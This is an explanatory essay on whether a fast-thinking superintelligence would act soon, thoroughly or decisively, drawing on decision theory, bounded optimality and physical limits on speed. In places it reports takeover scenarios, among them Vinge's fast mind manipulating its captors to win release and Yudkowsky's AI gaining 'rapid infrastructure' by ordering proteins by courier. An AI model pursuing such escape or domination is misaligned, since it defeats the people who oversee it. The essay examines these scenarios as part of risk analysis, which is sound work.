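# Would a superintelligence act quickly? Fast thinking, limited information and the meaning of optimal action

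## The question and the ideas it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every kind of thinking. Electronic hardware switches much faster than nerve cells fire, so many writers expect such a mind to think faster than a person. Some conclude that it would also act faster, assessing a new situation, working out the best response and carrying it out before people had noticed anything to respond to. Critics answer that other things besides thinking take time, and that a mind short of information may do best to wait, run a test, or make a blunt move that a far less capable agent could have chosen. The dispute is partly about forecasting AI and partly about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to.

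Suppose a mind runs a million times faster than a human one and is responsible for protecting a country's wheat. A fungus that nobody has seen before starts killing the crop in one valley. The mind has a dozen photographs, a weather record and everything ever published on plant disease. What does it do in the first second, the first hour and the first year? External time is measured by an ordinary clock, and subjective time is measured by how much thinking the mind does. One second of external time gives the mind about eleven and a half days of subjective time, an hour gives it 114 years, and a year gives it a million years. The fungus grows in external time. After the first second the mind may have a long list of hypotheses and a plan for testing each one, but it still has the same dozen photographs. It could order the valley burned at once, or ask a farmer to send in a leaf from the next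 field and wait two days.

### Soon, thorough, decisive

Talk of "acting quickly" conflates three properties. An agent acts soon if little external time passes before it acts. It deliberates thoroughly if it thinks for a long subjective time before it chooses. It acts decisively if it commits to a large step without hedging, that is, without keeping the means to correct or undo it.

Each of these can occur without the other two. A driver who sees a grey shape in the fog lifts her foot off the accelerator within a second, with hardly any thought and without committing herself to anything. A correspondence-chess player studies a position for three weeks, then moves a rook one square to see what his opponent will do. After ten years of putting off a decision about emigrating, a couple toss a coin one evening, sell their house and leave.

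People have to trade acting soon against deliberating thoroughly, because thinking takes time. A fast enough mind mostly avoids that trade-off, and the case for quick action rests on this. But thinking fast doesn't similarly make an action decisive. If the mind asked the farmer for a leaf at the end of the first second, it would be acting soon and after thorough thought, but committing itself to almost nothing. If it burned the valley instead, its action would also be decisive. Predicting that the mind will "act within a second" leaves open which kind of action to expect, and that difference is most of what matters to the people in the valley.

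A quick response is also weak evidence of quick thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief as promptly as any individual could, but the company does no new problem-solving at that moment. It spent months or years working out the procedures and incentives that put an employee there ready to respond. A superintelligence might likewise react instantly to whatever it had planned for. The question therefore specifies something the superintelligence has never seen, although general preparation, such as a standing rule to quarantine first, could still help.

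### Faster thought and better thought

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, among them creative scientific work, wisdom and dealing with other people. Under this definition, it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify because they are not intellects. They can do many things that no individual can, but they do much worse than one person at some tasks. For example, Bostrom points out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

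Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes different ways a mind can meet that definition. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence need not be faster than a person, but it is "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). The reading-group notes compare the two to ways one baker can be better than another, by baking the same cake in less time or by baking a better cake. Bostrom also describes a collective form, in which many smaller intellects work together.

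Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made much the same distinction two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something harder to describe. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's experience would add up to any human insight, which it presumably would not. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, likewise suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than processing speed, though they are harder to predict.

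In principle, extreme speed could make up for lower quality of thought, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of any computer program by hand. In practice, the person would first have to find the right program.

The distinction limits what we can conclude from speed alone. If the best plant pathologists could not identify the fungus from those dozen photographs in a thousand years, a mind that merely does their thinking faster cannot identify it either. A better mind might notice something in the photographs that no human ever would, but it too can use only what they contain.

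Even simple comparisons of speed tend to leave out time spent waiting. According to the reading-group notes, a person running at ten times normal speed might find a fact on the internet ten times faster. The person would read and type that much faster, but the pages would load no sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explicitly allows for such delays in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He supposes an AI that takes in information and produces actions at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, but adds that the physical world or the software it deals with may slow it down.

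### Belief, evidence and expected utility

Whether the mind should wait for the farmer's leaf depends on what it believes, what the leaf might show and how bad each mistake would be. Decision theory quantifies all three.

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident someone is of a claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should add up to 1. A credence can be read roughly as a betting price. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 should be willing to pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

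Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Under the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone about to take a long walk who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. If she takes her umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it whether or not it rains, which is worth 5 to her. If she leaves it, she either gets wet (worth 0) or stays dry with her hands free (worth 10). Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 from taking it,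 so she should take it.

An agent updates its credences on new evidence by a rule that Bayesians call conditionalization. It sets to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the others by a common factor until they add up to 1. Suppose that before she opens the curtains, the walker's credences are 50% for a dark sky followed by rain, 10% for a clear sky followed by rain, 10% for a dark sky and no rain, and 30% for a clear sky and no rain. She then opens the curtains and sees a clear sky. Her credences in both dark-sky possibilities drop to zero, and the remaining 10% and 30% scale up to 25% and 75%. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, and she should leave it.

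| What she knows | Credence in rain | Take umbrella | Leave umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtains closed | 60% | 5 | 4 |
| Dark sky | 83% | 5 | 1.7 |
| Clear sky | 25% | 5 | 7.5 |

With the curtains closed she could have thought for a century without learning which of the last two rows she was in.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The encyclopedia entry repeats its example with utilities of 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. Her ranking of the three outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. So the mind in charge of the wheat has to know how much worse a national blight is than a needlessly burned valley, not just that it is worse.

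The formula accounts for time through the acts and their outcomes, with no separate term for haste. Waiting two days for the leaf is an act like any other, and the fungus reaching the next valley in the meantime is one of its possible outcomes. Waiting can therefore have the highest expected utility of any act on the list, and an agent that waits for that reason is following the rule.

How far does a theory about human walkers carry over to a superintelligence? Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines an argument that advanced AI systems would behave as if they maximised expected utility. According to the argument, an agent that chooses in any other way could accept a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose something it values. Sophisticated systems would probably not be exploitable in this way, so they would probably be maximisers. At most, the argument shows how such systems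 are likely to choose, and it doesn't imply anything about how soon they would do so.

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends, but it has rivals. The encyclopedia's later entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists its main problems as infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. In practice, calculating expected utility also takes thought and time. Bostrom describes an ideal Bayesian agent that makes these calculations perfectly. *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes that nobody could build one, though it is a useful standard for judging imperfect agents.

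### Two positions

On one view, a fast mind should be expected to act both quickly and well. People distrust snap decisions because someone who decides in a second has had no time to think, but a fast enough mind would have had time. Vinge asks his readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, and three such years would take about a minute and a half of the masters' time. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), holds that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Defenders of this view also respond to the objection that the world is slow and hard to predict. One commenter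 in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable planner would make plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another, in the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of the supposed bottlenecks.

On the other view, limited information, uncertainty and irreversible consequences can make delay, or a crude action, the rational choice for any mind, however fast it thinks. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, coined the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. That takes experiments, and most experiments on living things take what Kelly calls "calendar time". Amodei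 gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with unlimited computing power that is still subject to physical law. They argue that in chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make large-scale motion unpredictable in a surprisingly short time. So a mind may think very fast and still lack the information it needs. Waiting can have higher expected utility than acting now if the missing evidence is on its way and a mistake would be permanent. If the evidence will come too late, a crude action that works tolerably whatever the truth is may be better than a refined one based on a guess.

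The two sides sometimes answer different questions. Kelly and Amodei are mostly concerned with how soon a superintelligence could get results, such as a cure or a working reactor. A mind could start on a cure in its first second and still need ten years of trials. Amodei rejects two extreme views, that superhuman intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and that it would add very little. He expects the truth to vary by task and field. His essay is evidence against instant results, but it has much less bearing on whether the first step would come early.

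"A superintelligence would act quickly" is a forecast, and it can be true despite exceptions: a mind that waits in one case out of a hundred still acts quickly as a rule. "A superintelligence would necessarily act quickly" covers every possible case, so a single coherent example of a fast, rational mind that does better to wait is enough to refute it. The wheat valley may be such an example, if the leaf is informative enough and the fungus slow enough. No single example can settle the forecast, which depends on what such a mind already knows, what it wants, what situations it meets and who else is acting. The writers who expect speed mostly make this weaker claim. Vinge wrote that the change would "probably" come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and Bostrom that a superintelligence "could" develop new technologies quickly.

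## The argument from speed

Writers who expect a fast mind to act quickly seldom set out every step of their reasoning. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Thinking takes a fast mind almost no external time.
2. More thinking finds better actions.
3. The evidence that the mind needs is already in hand, or soon will be.
4. Delay has a cost.
5. The mind can carry out its chosen action quickly.

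If all five hold, the mind acts soon, after thorough thought, and decisively.

A superintelligence has reason to act soon because thinking takes it little external time, while delay takes much more. The case for acting decisively rests mostly on premise 3, about evidence. A mind that expects to learn nothing more has little to gain by hedging, but one that expects a leaf in two days will want to be able to change course when it arrives.

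Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all argue for premise 1, and Yudkowsky and Soares also come closest to asserting premises 2 and 3. They argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page from the online companion to their book, that a good enough thinker can often skip a test because earlier observations already contain the answer. But they grant that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results, so they accept premise 5 only in part. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that both Bostrom's book and an earlier chapter by Yudkowsky describe scenarios in which an AI rapidly gains a dominant position over humanity. Those scenarios depend on something like all five premises.

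### How fast the thinking could be

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. Milan quotes Bostrom's description in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is 913 years.

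Bostrom then imagines that the mind, which thinks ten thousand times faster than a human, has a friend who drops a teacup. The mind watches it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. This somewhat overstates the time available. A cup that falls one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, or about 75 minutes of the mind's time, and it would have to fall nearly six metres to give the mind three hours. More importantly, the mind orders a new cup instead of catching the falling one, and if the replacement takes a day to arrive, the mind will experience the wait as 27 years.

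The same conversion works for any event in the outside world:

| Event | External time | At 100× | At 10,000× | At 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels once round the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 13 seconds | 22 minutes | 1.5 days |
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 45 seconds | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| The clock ticks once | 1 second | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| A person answers a message | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 69 days | 19 years |
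| A leaf arrives from the next field | 2 days | 200 days | 55 years | 5,500 years |

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates the speed advantage by comparing transistors with neurons. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. That still leaves a factor of 10,000 on hardware that existed in 2025.

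They consider this a generous allowance, but it covers only the information a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation took well over a thousand steps in series, though they acknowledge that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors it takes. So the figure of 10,000 is an estimate of what hardware could allow, and nobody has measured it in a working mind.

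Others put the number much higher or much lower. Critch's post *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* uses the full ten-million-fold ratio. Critch shows people slowed-down footage of other people and asks them to imagine AI systems making decisions and acting at that rate for a year. In the comments, one reader calls the figure completely implausible for a whole mind, because the heat from running a brain has to go somewhere. Another thinks a factor of 100 is "totally plausible" and that most of the argument still holds at that speed. A commenter on *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* also arrives at 100, by supposing that chips are ten million times faster than the brain but humans are 100,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* forecasts AI researchers running at ten or more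 times human speed soon after AI reaches human level.

These estimates differ by a factor of a million, and premise 1 is much more secure at the high end. A problem that takes a person a month of uninterrupted thought would take 2.6 seconds for a system that thinks a million times faster, seven hours at 100 times faster and three days at ten times faster. Three days is fast, but it's not "almost no external time" if the fungus is spreading. Smaller speed advantages could still be decisive in a contest. One of Critch's commenters compares a hundredfold advantage to a war, or a rivalry between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year.

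A single speed factor also doesn't distinguish working quickly from reacting quickly. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) discusses what it would take to build AI assistants with much faster reactions. To follow body language, such as a flash of surprise across someone's face, a model would have to handle far more fast-changing sight and sound than most models could at the time. A system could write an essay in seconds and still miss that flash of surprise. However, another of Critch's commenters points out that a fast mind could write a small program to handle the quickest part of a task instead of using its whole intellect, and that flies, with far smaller brains, already outmanoeuvre people.

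Physical limits leave room for much faster computers. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) estimates that components made of ordinary matter could switch about 10¹⁵ times a second before the energy involved started to break chemical bonds. Computers at the time were about 100,000 times slower. Quantum mechanics sets a higher limit, but a computer that reached it would be more like a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang than a chip.

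The speed of light is more of a constraint, because it limits how large a fast mind can be. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so the parts of a fast computer have to sit close together to exchange results on every cycle. Suppose half of a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human runs in one data centre and half in another, 10,000 kilometres away. A signal needs at least 33 milliseconds to cross, which is more than nine hours of the mind's time, so the two halves would have to work largely independently.

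Some problems are also hard to split up. To add a long list of numbers, many processors can each add a pair, then add the results in pairs, and so on until one total remains. But to calculate the paths of three bodies pulling on one another, a computer has to work out each moment before the next. Sandberg calls the longest chain of steps that must happen in order the critical path. Faster processors can shorten the time it takes, but more processors can't. That favours a speed superintelligence over a crowd of ordinary minds, though even a mind sped up a million-fold can face calculations too long to finish in time.

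None of this refutes premise 1. A compact mind that thought far faster than people do would need very little external time to do most of the thinking that people do. Premise 5 is harder to defend.

### Waiting for the world

Computing is still far from its physical limits, but Sandberg observes that communication has essentially reached them, because signals already travel at or near the speed of light. Sending a question along the Earth's surface to the far side of the planet and getting an answer back takes at least 0.13 seconds, the time light takes to circle the Earth. For the million-fold mind, that is a day and a half. Optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of light speed, so the same exchange over a real network would take more than two days of the mind's time.

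Faster sensors help less than one might expect. Sandberg writes that the world is "dim and noisy" to a fast sensor. A camera that takes a million times as many frames per second collects a millionth of the light in each frame, and at some point the noise from the random arrival of single photons hides the picture. The mind in charge of the wheat could watch the valley through such a camera, but it would mostly see darkness, and the fungus would not have grown noticeably between frames.

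Physical movement is slower still. One commenter on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* notes that the energy needed for a motion rises with the square of its velocity, so a military drone would need at least ten thousand times the energy to move a hundred times faster. To move a million times faster, a hand that normally moves at one metre per second would have to reach a thousand kilometres per second, roughly ninety times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

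According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom anticipates part of this problem and suggests that a speed superintelligence might cope with a slow world by being tiny or by living in a virtual one. Small machines respond sooner than large ones, and Sandberg agrees that a fast controller works best with small, fast equipment close by. These approaches would suit a mind that works with molecules or software, but they wouldn't help much with a valley full of wheat.

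People are slow too, and Sandberg notes that the slowest participant in any interaction sets the overall speed. Another of Critch's commenters suggests that a fast mind could partly get around this by talking to thousands of people at once, giving each of them its full attention. It could then send those who agreed to help wherever it needed someone physically present, but each person would still take ten minutes to reply and an hour to drive to the farm.

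Premise 5 still holds if a quick start is enough, as with the cure that still needs ten years of trials. The mind could send the order within milliseconds of deciding to burn the valley, even if the burning took a week, though somebody might notice and object during that time.

The gap between starting and finishing also weakens the case for expecting decisive action. Sandberg describes how a controller can keep a system stable if it reacts quickly enough compared with the system. Someone who reacts too slowly when steering a boat turns the rudder too far one way and then too far the other, so the boat sways. By the same reasoning, a mind with eleven days to think during every second of a week-long operation doesn't need to get the whole plan right at the start. Where it can observe the effects of its actions and correct them, it can begin with a small step and adjust. It therefore has less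 reason to commit to one large move, unless circumstances allow it only one.

Sometimes faster computing no longer leads to earlier action. An airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire. Dedicated electronics could do that in the early 1970s, and according to Sandberg, faster computing since then has mostly made the decision more sophisticated. The airbag still fires at about the same point in the crash, but the unit is better at determining whether it should.

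### Working on the bottleneck

Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to explain why faster thinking need not speed everything up equally. The trip takes three hours, including two on horseback to and from the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, so the whole trip takes an hour and twelve minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Even with instant travel, the shopper would still spend an hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times as fast.

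The general rule is that if a fraction p of a job speeds up by a factor of s, and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, p is two thirds and s is ten. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and usually apply it to adding processors, but it applies equally to a mind that thinks faster than it can run tests. Suppose a human team spends a hundred days on a research project, ninety-nine thinking and one running a test. A mind that thinks a million times faster would do the thinking in under nine seconds, but the project would still take about a day, so it would finish only about a hundred times faster. Making the mind another thousand times faster would save less than nine more seconds.

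Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic but argue that the slow part can be made faster. They write that a fast mind "would notice that the key bottleneck was waiting on experimental results" and would work on reducing the wait. The faster a mind thinks, the larger the share of a project's time it spends waiting, and the more it gains from shortening that wait. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to do this, including using quicker tests and running many tests at once. In the hundred-day project, replacing the one-day test with a one-hour test would make the project about 24 times faster again.

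They cite the Human Genome Project as a real case. It was expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. If "most" means more than half, the pace in those two years was more than five and a half times the average of the previous eleven. This is good evidence that people who keep working on a bottleneck can overcome it, but weaker evidence that they can do so soon, because the better equipment came late and the project still took thirteen years. A fast mind could have saved the time people spent thinking, but nobody knows how much of the thirteen years that was.

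In the most ambitious version of the reply, the mind builds itself faster tools. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagines an AI that has learned to predict how proteins fold and then orders what it needs by courier. Yudkowsky guesses that the AI might take about a week to obtain "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the physical world at large scale and high speed. The chapter's leading candidate is molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Once the AI had this infrastructure, events would happen on its timescale.

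A week at a factor of a million is about 19,000 years of subjective time. Yudkowsky expects that a mind with that long to think would find a quicker route than a courier, though he doesn't know what the route would be. In this scenario, premise 5 is false for a week and true from then on, provided that the mind can design working molecular machines almost entirely from theory. Premise 5 therefore depends here on premise 3, which concerns how much of the necessary evidence the mind already has.

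A more modest forecast for research in general is that some kinds of work would speed up far more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where reasoning or simulation is enough. Drug development and high-energy physics would gain less because their experiments are slow or expensive. People would not speed up, so the paper suggests that living through such a decade would be like living through an ordinary century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

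### Fast decisions on little data

Sandberg warns that a decision can be made only once it is certain enough that the condition for acting has occurred. When computers were slow, calculation sometimes delayed decisions. With fast computers, the delay is more likely to come from waiting for information, and an agent that acts before the information arrives takes on more risk. Sandberg suggests that the real limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty is acceptable in the situation.

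Financial markets offer an example. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, fought forty years earlier, and the price of oil jumped, apparently because trading algorithms treated the tweet as current news. Anyone who stopped to check would have traded too late. Sandberg writes that once the price had started to move, it became irrational to act on the truth alone.

A speed superintelligence would avoid those algorithms' mistake because it would have time to think. Before a human trader could react, it could reread the tweet, recall the date of the war and consider what else the message might mean. But if the tweet had reported a real explosion and no other source had yet confirmed or denied it, the superintelligence would still have had to choose between trading on a guess and waiting for a second report.

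Premise 3 therefore needs its own defence. Yudkowsky offers one in "That Alien Message", a story about how much a fast civilisation could learn from very little data. Two other questions remain open: whether an agent keeps finding better actions as it thinks more, and whether the losses from delay are large enough to justify acting before the evidence arrives. The answers to all three questions depend on what makes one action better than another when the agent doesn't know the outcome of either.

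## What makes an action optimal

According to the argument from speed, a fast mind thinks until it finds the best action. But "best" can mean several things, and even a very small example can show how they differ.

A town's water supply contains one of two contaminants, X or Y, and all the evidence leaves the two equally likely. The mind in charge can treat the water for X, treat it for Y, or shut off the supply. The right treatment is worth 100. The wrong one is worth −200, because it reacts with the contaminant and makes the water more poisonous. Shutting off the supply is worth 40 either way, because nobody falls ill but the town has to live on bottled water.

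| Action | If it is X | If it is Y | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for X | 100 | −200 | −50 |
| Treat for Y | −200 | 100 | −50 |
| Shut off the supply | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With these numbers, the mind should shut off the supply. Treating for X has a higher expected value only if 100p − 200(1 − p) is more than 40, where p is the mind's credence that the contaminant is X. That requires a credence above 80%. Yet whichever contaminant is in the water, the correct treatment would have been worth 60 more than shutting off the supply.

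### Four standards

In hindsight, the optimal action is the one that would have led to the best outcome. Shutting off the supply always fails this standard, because anyone who later learns what was in the water can name the treatment that would have been better. But an agent can't use this standard to choose an action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) list the definitions of optimality that theorists have proposed for AI agents, and comment that this one would require the agent to know its true environment in advance.

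Decision theorists usually call an action optimal if it has the highest expected utility given the agent's information. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if it acts this way at every instant, and note that perfect rationality "does not require omniscience". A mind that shuts off the supply meets this standard, so it has made no mistake even if it is unlucky and the contaminant turns out to be X.

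An agent that acts many times can also be judged by its policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of what it has done and seen. The best policy accounts for what the agent will learn along the way, so it can start with an action that looks bad on its own. Suppose that ten towns, one after another, find the same unknown contaminant in their water, and that treating one town reveals what it is. Shutting off all ten supplies has a utility of 400. Treating the first town on a guess has an expected utility of −50, but the mind can then treat the other nine correctly, at 100 each, for a total of 850. Guessing first is the better policy with as few as three towns (150 compared with 120). This is still expected utility, calculated for whole policies instead of single acts. It counts every town equally, which the first town's residents might well object to. If the mind could test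 a sample before treating anyone, it would do better still.

None of these standards accounts for the time and effort of working out what to do. Russell and Subramanian propose replacing perfect rationality with bounded optimality, which does account for them. An agent is bounded-optimal if its decision program does as well in its environment as any program its hardware can run.

### The best program for a given machine

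Nobody could build a perfectly rational agent for anything but a trivial environment, so Russell and Subramanian consider two weaker standards before proposing their own.

An agent with "calculative rationality" eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Making it a million times faster would still leave it 10⁴⁴ times too slow.

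An agent with "metalevel rationality" chooses the best combination of thinking and acting. The statistician I. J. Good had called this type II rationality and defined it as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". But deciding what to think about also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than the original problem.

Their solution is to ask for the best program instead of the best action or the best train of thought:

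l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments it might face, each with a probability, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. Since the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run, one of them must be best, but it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian, for example, say they cannot yet name the best chess program for a PC with eight megabytes of memory.

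Russell and Subramanian solve some small cases completely. Suppose a machine has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the machine has exactly six seconds, it should run the five-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the action's value by a fixed amount, it should run the procedure whose action is worth most after that reduction. If the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, one of the best programs runs the two-second procedure and then the five-second one, so that it soon has an action to fall back on. This program achieves an average value of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the seven-second procedure alone. In a model of a mail-sorting machine with letters arriving at irregular intervals, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the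 best single procedure, with no extra computing power. Russell and Subramanian conclude that an agent facing unexpected demands should probably have several default responses, from simple to sophisticated, which is one reason even a very capable agent might sometimes act crudely.

If the same machine were a million times faster, it could run all three procedures in 14 millionths of a second. A deadline a few seconds away would no longer matter, and the machine would always get 0.7. More speed wouldn't raise that to 0.8 unless someone also gave the machine a better procedure. Speed therefore narrows the gap between a bounded-optimal agent and a perfectly rational one where slow calculation caused the gap. It doesn't narrow the gap between a perfectly rational agent and one that knows the answer. In the water example, a person can do the sums in about a minute, and a mind a million times faster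 would get the same result.

The economist Herbert Simon started from the same problem forty years earlier. Under a strategy he called satisficing, an agent considers its options until it finds one that meets a threshold, its "aspiration level", and then stops. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. A threshold is a sensible way to decide if offers come in one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, even though a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000.

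Satisficing can also save a great deal of calculation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He could cut these to fewer than a hundred by looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described two ways to make a decision manageable. One can simplify the model until one can calculate the exact optimum, or keep the model more realistic and accept a decision that is good enough.

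According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon originally thought people satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". On that view, a superintelligence would have less need to satisfice. The chess example fits this view, but the house sale doesn't, because the seller can't know what the next buyer will offer, however intelligent the seller is.

### Too little evidence or too little thought

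Simon wanted a theory that suited both the information and the computing capacity that real agents have. Either limit can leave an agent unsure what to do, so the two are easily confused. Comparing the water supply with a bet from *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) shows the difference.

Suppose someone gives you a whole number below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) and asks whether it is prime. You win $1,000 if you answer correctly, lose $1,000 if you answer wrongly, and get $1 if you pass. You have no computer, but you know that the person picks a prime half of the time. A guess would gain you nothing on average, so if you don't have time to work out the answer, the best choice is to pass.

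As with shutting off the water supply, two possibilities are equally likely, a wrong guess carries a large penalty, and a modest safe option beats guessing. The difference is that you can work out the answer from the number itself, by dividing it by every prime up to its square root. That takes at most about 82,000 divisions. At a minute each, you would need 57 days without a break. A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish in five seconds and collect $1,000.

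The uncertainty about the number is computational, because the answer follows from information you already have. The uncertainty about the water is empirical. X and Y both fit all the evidence, so the mind's credence in X would still be 50% after a million years of subjective time.

Standard expected utility theory does not allow for computational uncertainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The statistician L. J. Savage, one of the theory's founders, saw that this was awkward. Someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent choose between algorithms, with probabilities for how long each will take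 and whether its answer will be right. To represent an agent unsure of its arithmetic, they allow for states of the world in which a composite number is prime.

The second standard, highest expected utility given the agent's information, implicitly assumes that the agent has finished thinking. This is very unrealistic for a human but much closer to the truth for a speed superintelligence, at least on problems the size of the prime bet. Once the agent has finished thinking, its expectations depend on its evidence and the beliefs it had before seeing any.

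### The ideal agent and its prior

In the water example, X and Y are equally likely by stipulation. In a really new situation, the mind isn't given any probabilities. It can update its credences on evidence, but it needs some credences to start with, which are called its prior.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a general answer in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computation. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then acts again. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce. In the standard version, it gives each a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, but no environment gets a weight of zero. AIXI updates these weights on everything it observes and chooses the action with the highest expected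 total of future rewards, counting later rewards for less. AIXI is not computable, so no real machine could run it, but it is useful here as the limiting case of an agent for which thinking takes no time.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter note that when a predicted sequence follows a computable rule, changing the machine changes the limit on the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor finds out after every guess whether it was right, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad starting belief about some other action can last forever.

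Leike and Hutter prove that it can, using what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as "keep the water supply shut off", they define an environment that behaves as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever from its first deviation. They call this outcome hell. Their prior gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

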